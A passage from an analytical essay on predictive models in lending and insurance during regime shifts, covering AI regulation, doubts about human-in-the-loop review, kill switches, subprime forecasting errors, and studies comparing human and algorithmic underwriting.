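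Bailey found that some banks had begun to consider what skills reviewers need to check overlays based only on judgement. Auditors thought banks would need several years to meet the statement's expectations in full. Banks trained their newer models on recent loans whose losses have yet to appear, so monitoring will have gaps for some time, however well a bank organises it.

British regulators have no separate rulebook for AI in finance. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused them of a "wait and see" approach. A deputy governor of the Bank of England rejected that description in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

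### Insurance guidance and the EU's AI Act

Insurance supervisors have mostly extended existing duties to AI. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates American state regulators, adopted a template bulletin under which insurers are expected to keep a written programme for controlling their AI systems, including checks for model drift. About half the states have issued a version of it. In an August 2025 opinion, the European regulator EIOPA asked insurers to match human oversight to the risk a system poses. Neither document is likely to cover a claims-inflation trend that an actuary picks by hand, although state regulators review that choice when they approve rates.

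The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, classes two financial uses as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt. The list does not include company lending, motor insurance or home insurance, so most of the insurance failures described earlier would fall outside the high-risk rules. Lawyers disagree about whether a plain logistic scorecard counts as AI under the Act.

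The EU AI Act requires sellers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and requires firms that use them to assign competent staff with the authority to do so. Those staff must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unusual results, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under the Act, they should also stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

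EU data protection law limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-reference agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The rule therefore still applies when a bank clerk signs off on whatever the score implies.

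### Doubts about the human in the loop

Laws and company policies often call for a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves a system's output before it takes effect. Regulators and firms became more sceptical of this safeguard during 2026. In February, industry participants told the Bank of England that existing controls were under strain as firms put generative AI and agents into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, officials at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

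According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the report on a global survey of regulators, firms and suppliers calls traditional manual oversight a poor fit for AI in finance, partly because automated errors are harder to detect and can spread further. The IFoA (2026), the professional body for British actuaries, also cautions against assuming a human in the loop is enough.

The volume of applications is part of the problem. A bank that receives 20,000 a month needs about seven full-time reviewers to give each one three minutes. In that time a reviewer can check that the income figure matches the payslip, but can hardly form an independent view of the risk. The automation bias described earlier makes reviewers even more likely to agree with the score.

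Under concept drift, even a careful reviewer with a light workload can miss the change, because the reviewer sees the same unchanged application forms that the scorecard uses. If defaults quadruple, someone who approves 40 loans a month would eventually see about three defaults from each month's loans instead of one, and could easily put that down to bad luck. A credit committee that reads about rents and looks at the whole portfolio has a much better chance of acting in time by changing the cut-off or adding an overlay.

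Reviewing single cases still lets people catch fraud, correct wrong records and hear customers' appeals. Whether their overrides predict default better than the score does depends on what they know that isn't in the model's data.

Holding senior managers accountable is not always enough. Executives at Silicon Valley Bank were accountable for its interest-rate risk but loosened the assumptions used to measure it. Accountable managers also need evidence that a model is failing and a reason to act before losses appear. In June 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on 12 proposed "sound practices" for senior managers who oversee AI adoption, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

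### Switching a model off

Trading firms have the longest experience of needing to stop a system quickly. In August 2012 a faulty software update at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fault was in ordinary trading software, not a predictive model, but a faulty model could lose money just as fast. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (July 2026) reported that the Bank was looking at similar switches for AI trading.

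There is much less evidence about banks' other models, and a widely repeated figure of 72% misstates it. The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 American banking professionals by a company that sells compliance software. The survey asked in which of four areas of incident response their institution was least prepared. The 72% combines the about 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators with the 34% who chose procedures for switching a model off.

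The American Banker article *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) has a headline that these answers can't support. The company's own press release also described the 34% as saying that such procedures "aren't in place". But each respondent had to pick one of four areas, so someone whose bank was excellent in all four would still have named the weakest, and someone whose bank had no procedures at all could have named only one gap. The respondents were individuals, so several may have worked for the same bank. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights read the figure correctly and argued that a bank has to decide before an incident who may switch a model off.

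The result shows that many bankers consider this a weak point. To learn how many banks could do without an important model, researchers would have to ask banks in a survey who has the authority to stop each such model, what would replace it, and when staff last tested the replacement.

Replacing the model is likely to be the harder part. If the bank with 20,000 applications a month switches off its scorecard and reviews each application by hand for 20 minutes, it needs about 44 underwriters. A bank that cut its underwriting staff when it automated can't find that many in a week, so it would have to stop lending or lower its standard of review. Keeping the previous scorecard as a fallback would help if the new one had a software fault, but after a regime shift the older scorecard might be no better, because its training data ended even earlier.

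## Whether people adapt faster than the models that advise them

A bank that switches off its scorecard after a regime shift is relying on its underwriters to judge the new conditions better than the scorecard would. If they can, the bank may have been wrong to depend on the scorecard at all. The case against the models runs as follows:

1. Models fitted to calm periods misjudge a new regime.
2. People who use these models keep to old assumptions longer than they would have without them.
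3. The losses that follow exceed what the models save in ordinary years.

The argument depends on all three claims. A failing model does little extra harm if its users notice the change as soon as they would have anyway, and a long delay may be acceptable if the model earns enough in the years between crises. The claim that models slow people down is the least studied, because testing it requires finding out what the same people would have done without a model.

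### Models with no crisis in their data

Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage results support the claim that data from calm periods mislead, but an earlier study shows that they don't have to. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) asked what an analyst could have worked out at the start of 2005. They fitted two statistical models to records of Massachusetts homeowners, one covering 2000–2004, when house prices only rose, and the other covering 1990–2004, which included a local fall in prices. They then gave both models the actual house prices after 2004 and predicted foreclosures among subprime buyers through 2007.

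| Buyers from | Share of foreclosures predicted, 1990–2004 model | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2000–2004 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Just over half | About 85% |
| 2005 | One third | 63% |

The model fitted to 2000–2004 data, which included no fall in house prices, did better than the one fitted to a longer period. The longer-period model gave too little weight to whether a buyer had borrowed from a subprime lender, and that mattered more than the missing price fall. The 2000–2004 model could still work when prices fell because its formula makes the risk of foreclosure rise at an increasing rate as the owner's equity shrinks, including when it drops below zero. A straight line fitted to the same data would have missed this acceleration.

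These forecasts depended on a suitable formula and on knowing what prices would do, and a scorecard that contains no house prices can't use either. Models fitted to data from a calm period could also produce very different forecasts. In September 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's tested a scenario in which prices fell by 30% for half of a pool of subprime loans and 10% for the other half. It predicted lifetime losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade bonds. Analysts at an investment bank ran the same scenario and got losses more than twice as large. Gerardi and colleagues note that anyone who wanted to stay optimistic could have chosen the model that forecast the lowest losses.

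Lenders and analysts mostly used databases that counted loans rather than homeowners, which made it easier to be optimistic about foreclosure risk. Suppose 100 homeowners each take out a mortgage and refinance twice, and ten of them end in foreclosure. The foreclosure rate is 10% of homeowners but only 3.3% of the 300 loans.

### What subprime analysts expected

Gerardi and his co-authors read reports that five large investment banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. Their main finding was that most of the analysts knew roughly what falling house prices would do but misjudged how likely a fall was, not that models had misled them.

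In August 2005 one bank set out five scenarios for house prices and gave each a probability.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the bank's meltdown scenario. The bank had predicted that a meltdown would cost investors 17.1% of the money lent, and by late 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22%. *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, a blog post about what appears to be the same report, attributes the report to Lehman Brothers and gives its predicted losses as 11.1% for the pessimistic scenario and 1% to 6% for the three better ones.

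If the three better scenarios averaged 4%, the expected loss was

(0.80 × 4%) + (0.15 × 11.1%) + (0.05 × 17.1%) = 5.7%

Raising the chance of a meltdown from 5% to 25%, and reducing the chances of the other scenarios in proportion, would have raised the expected loss only to about 8%. So even an analyst who was much more worried than the rest would have forecast less than half the loss that occurred.

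The analysts also knew what their data lacked. One bank wrote in June 2005 that it would not project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5% a year, because its model's data included no meaningful declines. Six months later the same bank called the risk of a national fall in house prices "remote", because prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972. This status quo assumption came from the historical record and did not require a model. Analysts at another bank pointed out that the record was much less reassuring after adjusting for inflation, because real house prices had fallen many times. Yet a month later, that bank's worst case still had prices rising by up to 5% a year.

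Once house prices began to fall, people were slow to accept it. The title of one bank's regular update on house prices mentioned "early stabilization signs" in December 2006, and the editions of January, February and March 2007 also found signs of stabilisation. In September it announced that prices were "near the bottom". Although the bank had new figures every month, it did not change its view until November 2007, when the title was "UGLY!". By the following May it expected prices to fall another 15%.

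Home buyers are a rough comparison group, since few of them had a statistical model. Foote and colleagues argue that these buyers were also over-optimistic about prices. If so, the models probably didn't cause the mistake, and the analysts might have been just as slow to adapt without them.

Models could still have made mistaken beliefs more expensive without making anyone hold them for longer. An investor who expects prices to rise may buy a few bonds, but may borrow to buy many more if they also think a tested model has measured the risk. One bank's report in October 2005 listed better data and quantitative models among the reasons to trust the subprime market. The ratings also had a strong record, as Standard & Poor's had downgraded only 0.5% of the 6,137 mortgage securities it rated AAA between 1978 and 2004.

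### Fund managers in recessions

Investment funds offer a more direct comparison, because some follow rules and others rely on a manager's judgement. In a working paper, Abis used the text of prospectuses to sort American equity mutual funds into quantitative and discretionary ones. She reasons that a computer can study far more shares than a person can but sticks to its strategy, while a manager has limited attention but can choose what to study. She expects managers to look for good companies in a boom and to study the direction of the whole market in a recession. She found that discretionary funds did better in recessions, which fits the idea that people adapt faster.

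Hedge fund returns mostly don't show people adapting faster than models. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) found in *Man vs. machine* that systematic funds, which follow rules with little daily intervention, performed about as well as discretionary ones between 1996 and 2014 after adjusting for risk. Three of the four authors had ties to Man Group, which runs systematic funds. In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) sorted about 5,000 funds using a language model trained on their strategy descriptions. The systematic funds had higher risk-adjusted returns from 1994 to 2015. Average returns were nearly the same, but the discretionary funds had more extreme losses. The sample includes only funds with at least 36 consecutive months of reported returns, which excludes funds that collapsed quickly.

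Chincarini (2009) also found higher risk-adjusted returns at quantitative hedge funds and suggested that better timing might explain them. According to a summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, quantitative funds gained 3.3% between January 2007 and March 2009 while the others lost 4.8%. Much of the difference in falling markets came from market-neutral funds, which balance shares they own against shares they have bet will fall. If the market drops by 30%, a fund with £100 million of each loses about £30 million on one side and gains it back on the other. Such a fund does well in a crash without detecting any change in the market, so these returns are not strong evidence that rules cope better in a crisis.

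The hedge-fund samples that end in 2014 and 2015 contain only two American recessions, so one unusual crisis can decide the result. Funds also choose their own style, so managers who prefer rules may differ in other ways from those who don't. The studies show that rule-based funds are not obviously worse in bad times, but not how a given manager would have done with a different tool.

### Loan officers in ordinary years

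*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 applications at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which were randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The published version (2024) adds that the two did equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but underwriters did worse than the algorithm as loans became riskier and more complex, and where underwriters had the most to gain from bending the rules.

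That is the main reason for sticking to the model. Even an honest override is hard to justify. The invented bank earns £300 on each £10,000 loan before losses and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults, so refusing an applicant raises expected profit only if the chance of default is above 5%. If the average chance is 2%, an officer who overrides the model to refuse applicants must pick ones who are more than two and a half times as risky as average. Refusing fifty applicants at random would cost the bank £9,000 in expected profit.

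If the true default rate has risen to 8%, the bank loses an average of £180 on every loan it makes, so fifty random refusals save £9,000. The officer no longer needs to tell one borrower from another, only to believe correctly that things have got worse. An experiment in an ordinary year therefore measures how well officers distinguish between borrowers, which matters less after a regime shift, and doesn't test whether they can recognise the shift, which matters most.

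People can add something in ordinary years when they have information the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. The firms used a platform on which a neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit, and all of them had relied heavily on the recommendation. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms a slider to move the limit up or down. Those firms departed from the recommendation by an extra 18% compared with the others. They raised some limits and cut others, and the increases were larger on average.

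Customers of the firms with the slider paid more promptly and had better later credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence; for other customers, the neural network did as well alone. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, the firms with the slider took on worse risks but increased their sales. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore have been a decision to accept more risk for more sales, a trade-off the network could not account for. The experiment was short and took place in a steady economy, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

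Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found much the same pattern at an online lender to small businesses, where loan officers made decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used information that wasn't in the standard data, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's. Cao reports a similar pattern among stock analysts in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*. An AI analyst predicted returns better than most human analysts, but people did better when predictions required knowledge of a particular firm or industry, for instance when a company was in financial distress. Combining the two removed many of the worst errors.

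### Car loans in the pandemic

The argument for human judgement is that people can act on news before it reaches any dataset. In March 2020 an underwriter could know that restaurants were closing and that a waiter with a perfect credit record might soon have no income. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested whether such knowledge helped, using American new-car loans from 2018 to 2022. The models were lenders' own scorecards and approval rules, which approved or refused the clearer applications and sent the rest to a credit analyst.

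Analysts get the harder cases, so simply comparing their loans with automated ones would be unfair. Khoei instead used credit score cutoffs at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, where the share of automated decisions jumped. At Nissan, the share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and Volkswagen had similar jumps at 660 and 700. A borrower who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719 but is more likely to get an automated decision. Khoei's comparison covered about 180,000 loans made to borrowers within 20 points of these cutoffs. She also compared all the loans of fully automated lenders, such as Ford's finance arm, with those of lenders that used both automation and analysts.

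| Months after the loan | Default rate, loans near the cutoffs | Extra defaults on automated loans, near the cutoffs | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 24 | 1.4% | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 36 | 2.7% | 14.3 points | 2.6 points |

The increase in defaults is for loans made after the pandemic began. For earlier loans, Khoei found no significant gap between the two methods near the cutoffs.

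The estimates near the cutoffs are implausibly large. An extra 14.3 percentage points is five times the sample's overall default rate. This is partly because of the method. In the pandemic period, crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 5.5 points after Khoei allowed for other differences, so she in effect divided the change in defaults at the cutoffs by 0.055. That turns a change of 0.8 points into 14.3. If something else had changed defaults at the cutoffs by 0.2 points, the estimate would move by 3.6 points.

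After the pandemic began, loans just above the cutoffs became larger and longer compared with those just below. Khoei interprets this as analysts becoming stricter, but lenders might instead have started offering better-scoring customers more generous terms. Nobody observed the analysts' reasoning, so Khoei inferred from the contracts that they discounted inflated credit scores and expected layoffs.

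The comparison between lenders gives more believable figures and supports the same conclusion, but the seven or so fully automated lenders differ from the others in more than their underwriting. They also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points relative to the mixed lenders, which may have pushed a few borrowers into default. Results were worst among people with low incomes and low credit scores.

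The gap near the cutoffs narrowed over the three years after the pandemic began. Khoei thinks the lenders had updated their models with new outcomes by then. If so, people's advantage lasted about as long as the label delay, as expected if it came from having news before the models' training data reflected it.

Lenders that used both automated and human decisions moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human ones. Khoei suggests they had too few trained analysts and couldn't quickly hire more.

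### Whether the model slows its user down

The analysts in Khoei's study made their own decisions from the lender's guidelines and their experience, without seeing the full reasons behind the automatic system's recommendation. Her results therefore suggest that people can adapt faster than models. They don't show whether people adapt more slowly when they can see the model's answer than when they can't, as they would if decision aids entrench status quo assumptions.

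ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment that offers some indirect evidence. Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, found that loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. If a simple prompt improved their decisions, they had not been using all of their own knowledge, as automation bias would predict. The experiment did not study a change of regime, but the unused knowledge would presumably be more useful during one.

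If an AI's assumptions are out of date, having a person in the process may even make customers more likely to act on them. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The quality was similar, but customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved.

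In March 2020, by contrast, online lenders to small businesses cut back or stopped lending within weeks because they no longer trusted their models, according to a study by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz that Khoei cites. The pandemic was front-page news, whereas the subprime analysts saw house prices slip a little each month and could take each fall for the last. Neither case is necessarily typical, but models seem most likely to delay people when a shift is gradual and nobody has announced it.

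### What the models save and what they cost

Even a model that slows people down may pay for itself. The invented bank makes £180 on an average loan. If automation raises that by 10.2%, as in the car-loan experiment, the bank gains about £18 a loan in an ordinary year. Suppose that in a bad year its automated loans default 2.6 points more often, as at Khoei's fully automated lenders. At £6,000 a default, this costs £156 a loan. The two balance when

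18 × (1 − p) = 156 × p

where p is the share of loans made in bad years. That gives p of about 10%, or one bad year in ten, which happens to be the frequency in the earlier examples.

The answer is sensitive to every input. If automation also saves £10 of an underwriter's time on each loan, it loses money only if bad years come more often than about one in six. With the 14.3-point estimate, it would lose money if they came more often than about one in fifty. The calculation also combines a comparison of machines with people and one of automated lenders with mixed lenders, and it treats losses on car loans like those on the bank's own loans.

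The claim that the costs exceed the savings is therefore unproven, and for a single lender the most reasonable estimates put the two close together. The claim is stronger for the financial system as a whole, because a single lender's calculations leave out the losses its failure would cause others. It is weaker if the alternative is an underwriter with a sales target, who may well lend too much in a boom even without a model.

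A lender could also automate most decisions and keep enough analysts to take over more of them in a crisis. Keeping those analysts would cost money every year, but less than giving up automation altogether. Khoei's findings on mixed lenders suggest that the analysts need to be trained beforehand.

### A study that could settle it

Khoei describes an ideal experiment as one that assigns applicants at random to people or machines both before and after a shock. To test entrenchment, it would need a third group:

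- The model decides alone.
- Loan officers decide without seeing the model's score.
- Loan officers see the score and can overrule it.

The difference between the two groups of officers would show how the score affects their judgement. The lender should keep each officer in one group for the whole study, since officers who have seen scores will remember them when they work without them. It should then send applications to the groups at random and compare profit per application, counting refused applicants as zero so that it doesn't need to know whether they would have repaid.

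The researchers could measure how quickly each group adapted before any loan went bad, by recording the week in which it began to refuse more people or lend smaller sums. To tell whether the change was wise, they would need to know which loans defaulted. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the default rate from 8% to 7%, they would need about 11,000 loans in each group. The car-loan experiment, with 140,000 applications, was large enough for that.

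The harder requirement is that the study must already be running when conditions change. If unaided officers earn £18 less on each loan, having them handle 5,000 loans a year would cost the bank about £90,000 a year, possibly for a decade. The slider experiment came close to meeting this requirement. If a random half of its firms had still lacked the slider in March 2020, the platform could have compared how fast the two halves cut their customers' credit. Because one shift is only one case, several lenders in different markets would have to take part.

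A cheaper version would give officers old loan files from before and after a past crisis, with the model's score attached to half of them. Officers who recognise the period will know what happened next, a problem that also affects tests in which a language model trades on past prices. The researchers could reduce this problem by using files from a foreign crisis that few officers remember.
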